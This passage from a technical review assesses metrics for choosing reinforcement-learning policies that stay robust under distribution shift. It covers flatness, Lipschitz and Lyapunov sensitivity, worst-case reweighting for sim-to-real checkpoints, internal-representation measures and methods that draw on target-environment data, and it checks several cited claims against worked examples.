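As written, this result gives an upper bound on robustness, but a guarantee requires a lower bound. Suppose weight changes within the flat region can shift one motor's command by up to 0.1 but another's by only 0.001. Flatness then provides no assurance about errors larger than 0.001 in the second motor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result with an added assumption that weight changes can move the action in every direction, but the guaranteed tolerance in this example would still be only 0.001. The result also leaves a gap because action noise varies from step to step, while a weight change is fixed for the whole episode.

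The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Lee and Yoon compared PPO, a standard training algorithm, with PPO plus sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains the policy to keep its return after the most harmful small weight change. On a two-legged walking task, returns without disturbance were similar, at 4,883 for PPO and 5,129 with SAM. Under action noise, they fell to 607 for PPO and 2,033 with SAM. The largest curvature of the return surface was 7,240 for PPO and 272 with SAM. These figures compare training methods, with five seeds each, so flatness, like simplicity, might mostly indicate which algorithm trained a policy. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an earlier finding that training with a bonus for random actions typically leads to flat optima.

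Two networks can also compute the same policy but differ in flatness. For example, a policy might multiply its observation by two weights in turn. If the weights are 1 and 1, adding 0.1 to the second changes the action by 10%. If they are 10 and 0.1, the policy is identical, but the same addition doubles the action. Noise proportional to each weight avoids this problem.

The result also depends on the threshold for failure. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how much weight noise stops half of a policy's 64 disturbed copies from solving the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much noise as PPO policies, depending on the thresholds used.

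Deployment itself sometimes changes the weights, because operators often compress language models by pruning them (removing parts of the network) or storing the weights at lower precision. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tuned to act as an agent in a simulated online shop. The model succeeded in 57% of tasks before compression, 45% with 6-bit weights, and 2% after the removal of a fifth of the channels in its feed-forward layers. A team that already knows how it will compress its model can compress every candidate that way and run them all in the baseline environment, instead of guessing which kind of weight noise resembles compression.

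### Sensitivity to observations

Sensitivity measures replace the disturbed return with a direct measure of how strongly a policy or its behaviour responds to small changes. The Lipschitz constant of a policy is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\lVert \pi(o) - \pi(o') \rVert \le L\,\lVert o - o' \rVert$$

for all pairs of observations. If $L$ is 5, a sensor error of 0.02 can change the action by at most 0.1. The exact constant is hard to compute for a large network. Multiplying the maximum amplification of the layers gives an upper bound that is often far too high, while sampling pairs of similar observations can miss the worst pair.

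The Lyapunov exponent measures the policy and environment together. It is the long-run rate at which two runs from almost the same state move apart:

$$\lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln\frac{d_T}{d_0}$$

where $d_0$ is a vanishingly small initial distance between the runs and $d_T$ is their distance after $T$ steps. If the gap grows from 0.001 to 0.008 in 20 steps, the estimated rate is $\ln 8/20$, or 0.10 per step. A negative exponent means that the runs converge.

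The two measures can disagree about which policy is best. Imagine a balancing robot whose tilt $x$ grows by 20% per step without correction. The policy pushes back in proportion to the measured tilt, with strength $k$:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - k\,(x_t + n_t) + w_t$$

Here $n_t$ is sensor noise and $w_t$ is a random push. The last two columns of the table give the long-run standard deviation of the tilt when only one kind of disturbance is present and that disturbance has a standard deviation of 1.

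| Strength $k$ | Lipschitz constant | Lyapunov exponent | Tilt from sensor noise | Tilt from pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.36 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −2.30 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Choosing the lowest Lipschitz constant selects the policy that lets the robot fall over. If a minimum baseline return eliminated that policy, the Lipschitz constant would select $k = 0.5$, the right choice for sensor noise, whereas the Lyapunov exponent selects $k = 1.1$, the right choice for pushes. The exponent can also penalize harmless differences, such as when two copies of a walking robot fall out of step but walk equally well.

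An adversarial test searches for the most damaging small change to each observation instead of adding random noise. In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (ul Abdeen and Jin, 2025), such changes reduced a hopping policy's return almost to zero at a strength of 0.5, while a policy for the simulated runner HalfCheetah kept about 1,500 of its 2,500 at a strength of 2. The single-step attack did more damage than the two multi-step attacks, although taking more steps usually makes an attack stronger. A policy may therefore do well because the attack was weak, so its return under attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case return.

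Ul Abdeen and Jin also removed weights from the same policies. They used the results to classify individual weights as fragile or robust, not to check whether the policies that best tolerate missing weights also best tolerate altered observations.

Making a policy more robust to attacks may also lower its ordinary return. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that robustness and return conflict in practice, although recent theory suggests they need not.

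### Reweighting what happened in simulation

Teams often choose among the checkpoints of a converged training run by trial and error on the robot. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, propose a way to rank these checkpoints using only ordinary simulator runs. They record how often each policy visits each state, then ask how low its average reward could be if the real robot visited those states in different proportions:

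$$\min_{\rho}\ \sum_s \psi(s)\,\rho(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s \frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)} - 1 \le k$$

Here $\psi(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, $q$ is the distribution of states in simulation, and $\rho$ is the altered distribution, whose probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. The constant $k$ limits how much $\rho$ can differ from $q$. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the global optimum.

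Suppose policy A earns a reward of 1 in 90% of its steps and 0 in the rest, while policy B always earns 0.85. A has the higher average in simulation, 0.90 against 0.85. With $k = 0.25$, the worst allowed distribution raises the share of A's bad steps from 10% to 25%. A's score falls to 0.75 while B's stays at 0.85, so the method chooses B. For small $k$, the score is the average reward minus $\sqrt{k}$ times its standard deviation, so the method penalizes policies whose reward varies from step to step. It cannot account for a failure that never occurred in simulation, because it only reweights states that the policy visited there.

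Khor and Weng present a theorem stating that this score ranks policies at least as reliably as simulated reward for every $k$. The example contradicts it. If the simulator were perfectly accurate, A would be the better policy, so simulated reward would rank the two policies correctly and the worst-case score would reverse them. The proof assumes that reweighting reduces the variance of reward, but in this example the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the hardware trials.

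The trials used walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot from two training runs. In the first trial, 13 policies stepped in place on the real robot. Rank correlation with real reward was negative for training reward and below 0.25 for reward in a second simulator. An adversarial test, in which a trained attacker pushed on the simulated robot's joints and body, did slightly worse than the undisturbed simulator. The worst-case score did at least as well as these alternatives across the values of $k$ shown, and reached 0.55 at $k = 2.5$.

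A correlation of 0.55 across 13 policies has a p-value of about 0.05, without correcting for the choice of the best $k$ after seeing the real ranking. Khor and Weng give no rule for setting $k$ in advance. The real reward also omitted the pelvis's position and speed, which the robot's sensors could not measure directly, so the trial mainly compared how steadily the policies moved.

The second trial tested five policies on a surface of foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. Under the main reward function, the disturbed simulation already ranked them perfectly, so worst-case scores could not improve the ranking. Under a reward for stability alone, the disturbed and undisturbed simulations both had a correlation of −0.3 with the real results. Worst-case scores raised the correlation to 0.3 in the undisturbed simulation and to as much as 0.9 in the disturbed one. With only five policies, a random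 ranking reaches 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

### Whether tolerance carries over

A disturbance test is useful only if policies that tolerate the disturbance also tolerate the changes in the target. The balancing robot shows that they may not, and the same happens with trained policies. On the two-legged walking task, Lee and Yoon also tested RARL, which trains a policy against an adversary that disturbs it. RARL kept 99% of its return when the robot's torso was 20% heavier, but only 64% when friction was 12% lower and only 19% when noise was added to its actions. Ordinary PPO kept 95% with the lower friction and 16% with the heavier torso. Testing with extra mass would therefore have ranked RARL far above PPO, and testing with lower friction would have reversed the order. The SAM version had the highest return in all three tests,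 so some policies do tolerate a range of disturbances.

In a broader comparison, Wang and colleagues trained language-model agents for text-based household tasks in four ways: without disturbances, with equal noise on every channel, with SAM, and with their own method, which adds less noise to sensitive channels. The table shows average success rates over three seeds.

| Test | No disturbance in training | Equal noise | SAM | Sensitivity-scaled noise |
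|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 87.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 91.9% |
| Channel noise of 0.20 | 65.0% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 75.9% |
| 5% of channels dropped at random | 54.6% | 57.8% | 55.6% | 64.6% |
| 20% of channels pruned | 41.7% | 23.7% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| 4-bit weights | 47.8% | 39.2% | 59.6% | 48.1% |

Channel noise and random dropping rank the four methods identically, perhaps because both act on the same channels at random. The rankings under channel noise and with 4-bit weights have a correlation of zero. Training with equal noise gave the second-best results under noise but the worst with 4-bit weights, so performance under channel noise would be a poor basis for choosing an agent for 4-bit deployment. A composite score such as *ARCUS-H*'s can hide these reversals.

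A simulated disturbance meant to represent a real one may not affect the robot's movement in the same way. In the second humanoid trial, Khor and Weng represented the uneven surface by pushing the simulated feet and ankles with forces of up to 20 newtons. The pushes made the joints move randomly and irregularly, unlike the robot's gait on the real surface, which was closer to its gait in the undisturbed simulation.

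Disturbance tests that agree with each other may only be measuring baseline return. In the online shop, Wang and colleagues' four training methods ranked in the same order under channel noise, random dropping and 6-bit weights, and that order nearly matched their ranking by undisturbed success rate.

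## Metrics computed from internal representations and learned world models

Disturbance tests can distinguish policies only under the changes the tester thinks to try. Examining the policies' networks might reveal other differences. Suppose two policies have learned to pick up a red cube, one locating it by shape and the other by colour. While every cube is red, both may act identically, but their intermediate calculations differ. The results of those calculations, the activity of a network's hidden layers, form its internal representation of the observation. Some agents also have a world model, a network that predicts the next observation or reward from the current situation and an action.

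Two networks with very different hidden layers earn the same return in every environment if they would choose the same action after every possible sequence of observations. A useful metric therefore has to pick out the internal differences that would change behaviour after a shift.

### What a robust agent must represent

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent able to cope with enough different shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. This result is the main theoretical reason to examine an agent's internal representations. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. It can be used to predict the result of an intervention, such as moving an object, which is generally impossible from correlations alone.

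The proof relies on four assumptions:

1. The agent makes a single decision, which affects its payoff but not the environment.
2. The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.
3. For every shift in a large family, the agent has a policy whose expected payoff is at most $\delta$ below the best possible. The family includes changes such as fixing a variable or moving an object by a set distance, and all random mixtures of these changes.
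4. The environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced cases where, for example, a variable affects the spread of the payoff but never its average.

Under these assumptions, the agent's policies contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the variables that affect the payoff. The reconstruction is exact when $\delta$ is zero, and for small $\delta$ its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$.

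For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a part is on the left or right of a table, and the part is normally on the left 80% of the time. A tester leaves the part alone with probability $q$ and otherwise moves it to the right, so it is on the left with probability $0.8q$. An agent that knows $q$ should guess left only when $0.8q$ exceeds 0.5, so it should switch at $q = 0.625$. An observer who finds that switching point can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the original 80%. If the agent may fall 0.02 short of the best payoff, it could switch anywhere between 0.6125 and 0.6375, and the observer's estimate would lie between 78% and 82%.

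A frozen policy that gets no information about $q$ makes the same guess every time, so it must do badly at some values of $q$. The theorem therefore applies to agents that can detect or learn what has changed and adjust to it. Many candidate policies can't do this for most shifts, so they don't satisfy the third assumption.

The theorem also limits what anyone can learn from baseline data. The joint distribution of two variables generally does not determine which one causes the other, but an agent needs to know this to handle shifts in both. Goal misgeneralization involves a similar ambiguity, because training does not determine which goal the agent should pursue after the shift.

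### Extending the theorem to reinforcement learning

The first assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions change the environment and so affect later rewards. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their procedure recovers causal knowledge from an agent's optimal policies even when its actions affect the environment, and they show how to apply it to sequential tasks where the agent observes only part of the state.

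Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed a different requirement. Nayebi's results need only low regret on average over a set of tasks, and they allow policies that act partly at random. The proofs turn predictions into bets on whether an event will happen. If the event's probability differs from one half by $m$, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its regret as a share of the best achievable success rate is

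$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

For an event with a probability of 80%, $m$ is 0.3 and the regret is $0.75w$, so an agent with 3% regret on such bets makes the worse bet at most 4% of the time. For an event with a probability of 51%, even an agent that always bets the wrong way has only about 4% regret. Low regret is therefore evidence of good predictions only for events that are clearly likely or unlikely.

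When the agent observes the whole state, the bets can concern how often an action leads to a particular next state in $n$ attempts. If $\bar\delta$ is the average regret on these bets, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}} \;+\; \bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma} \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1/2. With 100 attempts and 2% regret, the best choice of $\gamma$ makes the first two terms add up to about 0.18. A guarantee that allows probabilities to be off by 0.18 on average leaves room for candidates with quite different models.

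Nayebi also proves that if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with high confidence, an agent with low regret on such pairs must have a memory that distinguishes the histories. Otherwise, it would often lose one of the bets. However, agents that make the same bets can have different predictions, because an agent that gives an event a probability of 60% and one that gives it 90% will both bet that it will happen.

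All these results depend on which tasks the agent has to perform. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal agent concerned only with immediate outcomes does not need to learn how its actions change the state. Similarly, a policy with low regret in the baseline environment must represent the distinctions that matter there, but it may not represent those that matter only in the target environment.

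### Why a good model does not guarantee a robust policy

The theorems establish that a robust agent must have a good model, but this does not imply that the candidate with the better model is more robust, which is what a selector needs to know.

Richens and Everitt prove a partial converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for each shift. But a network might contain such a model without using it to choose actions. For example, a hidden layer could record the position of a cube accurately while the layers after it respond only to the cube's colour.

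A policy's return also depends on the rule that turns the network's output into an action. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained a network to imitate people landing a simulated spacecraft. The network had an average return of 185.6 over 20 episodes when actions were sampled from its output probabilities, but −190.2 when it always took the most likely action. In their successful landings, the human pilots had fired the main engine on 42.3% of steps, and the network learned this rate as a probability. Where the network gives firing a 55% chance, always taking the most likely action fires the engine continuously. A metric computed only from the network's weights and hidden activity would give both versions the same score.

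An agent without a good causal model can't handle the whole family of shifts in the theorem, so a poor model could in principle be a reason to reject a candidate. But a deployment may involve only one of those shifts, which the agent might handle well. The reconstruction procedure also has little practical use for selection. It requires the agent's policies under many shifts, and someone who can simulate those shifts can measure the agent's return under each one directly.

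### Encoders tested on new colours and a real robot

The largest direct test of representation metrics is in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021). A robot finger with three joints had to reach or push a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. An encoder compressed each camera image to ten numbers, and the policy received these along with the finger's joint angles and velocities and, for pushing, the target position.

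Träuble and colleagues trained 240 encoders on simulated images with eight cube colours, then froze them. They trained 20 reaching policies with each encoder and ten pushing policies with each of 96 encoders. They then repeated the policy training with a penalty on the weights of the policy's first layer, for a total of 11,520 policies. They trained all the policies with only four cube colours.

This design separates two kinds of shift. In the milder one, the cube's colour appeared in the encoder's training data but not in the policy's. In the stronger one, it appeared in neither. The table shows which metrics were related to return in simulated reaching.

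| Metric | What it measures | What it needs | Colour familiar to encoder | Colour new to encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | How poorly a decoder can rebuild the image from the ten numbers | Training images | Related | Unrelated |
| ELBO | Quality of reconstruction, with a penalty for a complicated code | Training images | Related | Unrelated |
| Small-network score | How accurately a small neural network can recover joint angles and the cube's pose and colour from the ten numbers | Labelled images | Related | Much weaker |
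| Boosted-tree score | The same, using decision trees | Labelled images | Unrelated | Unrelated |
| Disentanglement | Whether each of the ten numbers carries a separate factor | Labelled images | Weakly related | Unrelated |
| Generalization score | The small network's accuracy on images with colours it did not train on | Labelled images with a similar shift | Related | Most strongly related |

The first two metrics in the table are the only ones that can be computed from ordinary baseline observations, because they need neither labels nor shifted images. Their rank correlations with return were around 0.4 in magnitude when the encoder had been trained on the colours, but close to zero when the colours were new. Similarly, baseline return was related to return under the milder shift but not under the stronger one.

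ELBO and reconstruction loss were also related to baseline return, so they may have added little information beyond it. Träuble and colleagues did not report correlations for these two metrics after controlling for baseline return. They did run a similar check on disentanglement, and its weak relationship with return under the milder shift disappeared after they adjusted for the small-network score. Disentangled encoders seem to have done slightly better only because they also preserved more information about the scene.

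The generalization score worked under both shifts, but it needs labelled images that contain a similar shift. A simulator can produce these easily because it stores the cube's position and can change its colour. But the simulator can also run the finished policies with the recoloured cube and measure their returns directly. The score is more useful earlier, for choosing an encoder before training any policies, because training a policy to reach takes about 1,000 times as much computing as training the small network.

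All these metrics describe the encoder, so they give the same score to every policy that uses it and cannot help choose among the 20 reaching policies trained with one encoder. Half of the encoders also had noise added to their training images, which improved return on unfamiliar colours. The generalization score may therefore partly reflect whether an encoder was trained with noise, which someone choosing an encoder could find in the training settings.

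### From recoloured cubes to hardware

Träuble and colleagues also ran 960 of the reaching policies on the real robot with a red cube. Red had appeared in training, but real images were unfamiliar to the encoders. Success on the robot was related to return on unfamiliar colours in simulation and to the generalization scores, especially the one computed from labelled real images. Reconstruction loss on simulated images was also related to success on the robot, though more weakly, despite being no help with unfamiliar colours in simulation. A metric that fails under one shift can still be somewhat useful under another.

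They then picked 50 policies whose encoders had high generalization scores on real images and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. That is a good result for policies trained without images from the real robot, but the trial included no low-scoring policies, so it doesn't show how much the selection helped.

Some shifts hardly require selection. When Träuble and colleagues replaced the simulated cube with a sphere in a familiar colour, every policy tested still came within 5 cm of the sphere on average, although no encoder had trained on one.

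*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Internal Models Is Correlated with Reward* (2021) altered the length and mass of simulated robots' limbs instead of their camera images. Models separate from the robots' policies learned, without reward, to predict how actions change the state. These models' performance on the altered bodies was correlated with how much reward the policies lost.

This could be useful where someone can record movements on the altered robot but cannot measure reward. However, the correlation may arise simply because a large change to the body is likely to harm both a predictive model and a policy. In that case, the model's errors would indicate how severe the change is, but not which of several policies copes with it best.

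### Causal emergence

Causal emergence measures how well a whole system predicts its own future, beyond what its parts predict separately. In a common example, the centre of a flock of birds may be a good guide to where the flock will go next, even if no individual bird is.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, use a measure called $\Psi$. Let $y_1,\dots,y_N$ be the current activities of $N$ neurons, let $V$ be a summary of the whole, like the centre of the flock, and let $V'$ be the value of that summary one step later. Then

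$$\Psi = I(V; V') - \big[\, I(y_1; V') + \dots + I(y_N; V') \,\big]$$

The first term is the information the summary carries about its own next value. The second is the sum of the information each neuron alone carries about that value.

Suppose two neurons switch on and off at random, but they either always match or always differ. Let $V$ record whether they match. The current value of $V$ gives one bit of information about its next value, while either neuron alone gives none, so $\Psi = 1 - 0 = 1$.

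Now suppose that both neurons copy a value $V$ that never changes. Each neuron predicts $V$ perfectly, so $\Psi$ is $1 - 2 = -1$. With 500 such neurons, it would be $-499$. $\Psi$ subtracts the same information once for every neuron, which makes it strongly negative in large networks with a lot of duplication. A negative value does not rule out emergence, so Rajpal and Goodman use $\Psi$ mainly to compare networks.

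One study trained networks to predict the next value of a time series. The networks had 500 neurons with fixed random connections, followed by a small trainable layer called a bottleneck. The training data came from three systems, including the chaotic Lorenz attractor, randomly rotated into ten dimensions. The networks were tested on new rotations of these systems and on three systems not used in training. Versions without the bottleneck learned the training data but failed both tests.

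During training, prediction error fell steadily, while $\Psi$ first fell and then rose. Trained networks whose summaries better predicted their own next values made smaller errors. When summaries were equally predictive, errors were smaller in networks whose individual neurons carried less information about the summary's next value. Both results are consistent with emergence helping a network generalize.

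The regression behind these results combined the training systems with the new ones, so it did not test generalization alone. It accounted for differences between systems but had no separate term for the difficulty of the prediction task. Harder tasks had both higher $\Psi$ and larger errors, so choosing the highest $\Psi$ across tasks would tend to favour networks with larger errors. In the same experiment, errors on familiar and new systems had a correlation of 0.34 across all the networks, but this fell to 0.03 after Rajpal and Goodman controlled for difficulty.

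These networks predicted time series and took no actions. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, trained reinforcement-learning agents in six environments, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. For each environment they used two algorithms, two network designs and ten seeds, and measured causal emergence in a hidden layer of 64 neurons. Their measure adds what the whole layer predicts about its parts' futures to what it predicts about its own future, counting only what the parts don't predict separately. Its values are therefore not comparable with $\Psi$.

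Pigozzi and Levin then tried to predict each run's final reward from measurements taken in the first 20% of training. In all six environments, causal emergence predicted it better than any of five standard measures of hidden activity, such as entropy and autocorrelation. A predictor using all five together did better than causal emergence alone in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the five improved predictions in three environments and did not worsen them in the other three.

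The comparison did not include early-training reward, the obvious metric for deciding which runs to continue. Each environment also had runs from two algorithms, so the predictor may have separated the algorithms without being able to rank the seeds of either one.

For policy selection, the larger limitation is that the final reward was measured in the training environment, where anyone with finished policies can measure it directly. Pigozzi and Levin leave whether causal emergence predicts performance in new environments to future work.

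It's also unclear whether a selector should prefer rising or falling emergence. Pigozzi and Levin scored how closely the overall change in emergence during training pointed in the direction of higher reward, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). The score ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 in five environments but was −0.95 in the Minecraft-like game. Both teams also estimated information by assuming that neural activity follows a normal distribution, so their estimates detect only linear relationships. In the first example, no weighted sum of the two neurons' activities is correlated with whether they match, so this kind of estimate, applied to those activities, would miss the purest case of emergence.

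### Choosing checkpoints of a world model

Smolyanskiy and Shock tested internal metrics on a more practical selection problem. They trained world models on 872 human-piloted episodes of the same spacecraft-landing task, LunarLander, and saved 100 checkpoints from each run. A planner chose actions by trying hundreds of 25-step sequences inside the world model, refining the best ones and carrying out the first action. Every checkpoint used the same planner, so choosing a checkpoint meant choosing a policy.

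Prediction error was a poor guide to which checkpoint landed best. In one run, the average return peaked at 153 and later collapsed while the error on held-out data kept falling. Returns collapsed in five of eight runs that differed only in their seeds. With the same seed, data and settings, a run on one type of graphics card had an average return of −31.9 over its last ten checkpoints, and a run on another had 157.6.

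To explain such failures, Smolyanskiy and Shock proposed the reward observability fraction. The world model describes the current situation with 272 internal numbers. Changing some combinations of them would alter at least one of the next 25 predicted observations, so an error in those combinations is detectable in principle. Changing other combinations would have no visible effect. If $r$ is the gradient of predicted reward with respect to the internal numbers, and $P$ projects it onto the detectable combinations, the fraction is

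$$\mathrm{ROF} = \frac{\lVert P r \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A low value means that predicted reward depends heavily on things the model cannot check against upcoming observations.

The value also depends on how the internal numbers are scaled. Suppose a model has two of them, its reward prediction depends equally on both, and observations reveal only the first. The fraction is then 1/2. Tripling the first number and adjusting the rest of the network to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the fraction to 1/10.

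The first two versions of the paper claimed that this measure could select good checkpoints. In the run they analysed, its rank correlation with return was −0.71. Smolyanskiy and Shock withdrew the claim after testing more runs, where the correlation ranged from −0.71 to 0.79. They also used 19 runs to set a rule for detecting collapse, then applied it unchanged to 13 later runs. It detected two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm.

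The next step was a screen of 27 measures, including prediction errors and several properties of the model's internal dynamics. Each measure had four summaries, such as its average over training and its final value, which made 108 possible predictors. The screen used 17 training runs to test whether any predictor was related to the size of the drop in return or to the final return.

The best of the 108 predictors had an absolute correlation of 0.82. To see how easily chance could produce a correlation this large, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the outcomes among the runs, recomputed every correlation and recorded the largest. The resulting thresholds ranged from 0.755 to 0.882, depending on the outcome and the runs included, and no predictor passed the threshold that applied to it. On 12 new runs, the best predictor's correlations with the two outcomes were −0.17 and −0.09.

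Rescaling the internal numbers to remove their dependence on units made the pattern more consistent. The corrected fraction correlated positively with return in 20 of 22 LunarLander runs and was nearly uncorrelated with it in the other two. But in all eight runs on Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a point, the correlation was negative, from −0.73 to −0.40. A rule learned from LunarLander would therefore have favoured the worse checkpoints on Reacher. Smolyanskiy and Shock noticed the pattern only after the fact and have not tested whether the corrected measure predicts collapse.

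These trials involved no distribution shift, so the metrics failed to predict return even in the environment that the training data came from, which is easier than predicting it in a shifted one. The evidence comes mostly from one task and a few dozen runs. It also concerns planning with a world model, so other internal metrics may do better on ordinary policies.

One likely reason for the failure is that most of the measures evaluated the model on logged human flights or short predictions starting from them, whereas the planner's choices lead to other situations. The models also predicted rare events poorly. The penalty for a crash is 100 points, but 25 steps before a crash in the human data, the models predicted a loss of only 7 to 10.

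Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend running a few real episodes with the planner instead. Those episodes should be separate from the ones used to measure the chosen policy's final performance. In a related experiment, they trained policies entirely inside the world model and picked the best of 20 checkpoints using 100 episodes. That checkpoint averaged 217.5 on those episodes and 189.5 on 100 new ones.

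## What rewardless or logged data from the target adds

Most of the metrics so far use only baseline data, so the person choosing a policy has to guess how the target will differ. A few photographs of the real workspace can reduce this guesswork, and recordings of a robot working there can reduce it further. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most target data needed. Those from 2019 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest because they were tested on an earlier generation of networks.

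### Photographs of the real workspace

In 2021, Leibovich and colleagues proposed a selection score called Validate on Sim, Detect on Real (VSDR), based on the idea behind domain randomization. If training on varied textures and lighting has worked, real images should resemble one more variation. The score has two parts.

1. Run each candidate in simulated scenes whose textures and lighting were not in its training data, and record its performance $s$.
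2. Record the activity of one hidden layer while the candidate runs in the simulator it trained in, and fit a Gaussian mixture (a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters) to that activity. Then feed the real images through the network. The average log-likelihood $r$ of the new activity indicates how familiar the images are.

The score rescales both parts to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

$$\mathrm{VSDR} = \frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}} \cdot \frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

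A candidate needs to do well on both parts, because the worst candidate on either part gets zero. The rescaling also makes the score depend on the whole candidate set, so adding one very bad policy can reorder the others.

To test the score, the researchers had each of their 60 policies attempt 49 grasps on the real arm, then repeated the evaluation. Success rates ranged from 0% to 92%. The two rounds ranked the policies almost identically, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.98 depending on the performance measure, so noise in the target results was a much smaller problem than in most hardware tests. The researchers compared 225 versions of the score, which differed in the hidden layer, the number of clusters, the simulated test and the measure of real performance. VSDR ranked the policies better than simulated performance alone in 87% of them, and better than familiarity alone in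 86%.

Familiarity alone was inaccurate and depended heavily on the detection method. For example, mixtures with only one or two clusters did noticeably worse than larger ones. One reason to expect inaccuracy is that familiarity doesn't imply skill. A policy that never learned to grasp may still process real images much as it processes simulated ones.

Log-likelihoods from different networks are also hard to compare. Halving the activity of a 100-unit layer and doubling the weights that follow it leaves the policy's actions unchanged but raises the log-likelihood by $100 \ln 2$, or about 69. A candidate could therefore rank as more familiar only because its hidden layer operates on a smaller scale.

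How much the real images helped depended on the difficulty of the simulated test.

| Randomization in the simulated test | Average gain in rank correlation from adding real images | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 162% |
| Mild | 8% | 29% |
| Heavy | 5% | 19% |

The images mostly made up for an easy simulated test. When the test already included heavy randomization, they added little.

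The images were easy to collect, since 64 pictures of starting positions worked about as well as 704 images from complete demonstrations. However, the experiment covered one grasping task and randomized only the appearance of the scene, and still images cannot show that a joint has more friction than the simulator assumes. The correlation also rose when the researchers removed some of the seeds or nearly identical training settings, so the score seems better at separating training settings than at choosing among similar policies.

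### Agreement between models

Unlabelled target data can also help when there are several models to compare. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often two image classifiers give the same answer, which requires no labels. They found that when accuracy before and after a shift falls on a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks does too:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted agreement}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original agreement}) + b$$

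The slope $a$ and intercept $b$ of the agreement line are nearly the same as those of the accuracy line, so one can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate each model's shifted accuracy from its original accuracy.

For a re-collected version of a small-image benchmark, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A model with 95% accuracy on the original benchmark has a probit value of 1.645. The line converts this to 1.205, or 88.6% accuracy, while the true accuracy line gives 87.9%. On data sets where the pattern held, the average error of such estimates was at most two percentage points.

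This is useful for predicting how accurate a model will be, but in its simplest form it cannot improve the choice of model. A line with a positive slope preserves order, so the classifier with the highest original accuracy also gets the highest estimate. However, users can apply the method without labels to check whether to trust the original ranking. On the tissue samples from several hospitals, accuracy before the shift was a poor guide to accuracy after it, and users could have suspected this because the agreement line explained only 23% of the variation.

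The check can fail when the models are too alike. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested models lightly fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Models that differed only in the order or subset of their training data made similar mistakes under shift, so they agreed too often and the agreement line underestimated the loss of accuracy. Only starting the final layer from random weights reliably restored the pattern. On corrupted images, the average percentage error of the accuracy estimates was about 15% with random final layers and 37% with reordered data. Many robot policies now start from a shared pretrained model, so the same problem could affect them.

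There appears to be no published version of agreement-on-the-line for reinforcement-learning policies. In the closest result, Hussing and colleagues measured how much two critics within one training run disagreed early in training. Across 18 tasks, this early disagreement explained 77% of the variation in how much critics from different seeds later disagreed. It predicts disagreement between runs, not how any run would perform in a new environment.

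Extending the method to policies would be difficult because good policies often choose different actions, as the Atari agents did, and because observations within a run depend on each other and on the policy's earlier actions. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) similarly points out that researchers designed and tested disagreement methods mainly on separate images and texts, and that networks of connected data points add complications.

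### Recorded movements and a model of the dynamics

Recordings of a robot moving in the target environment also contain information about its dynamics. Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used such recordings to predict how well simulator-trained policies would control a real robotic hand. Alongside each policy, they trained a model $f$ on simulator data to predict the next change of state. They then measured its average error on $N$ recorded steps from the real hand:

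$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log f(s_{t+1}-s_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A lower value means that a model trained under the same conditions as the policy predicted the real movements better. The recordings can come from any policy, including a poor one, and need not include rewards.

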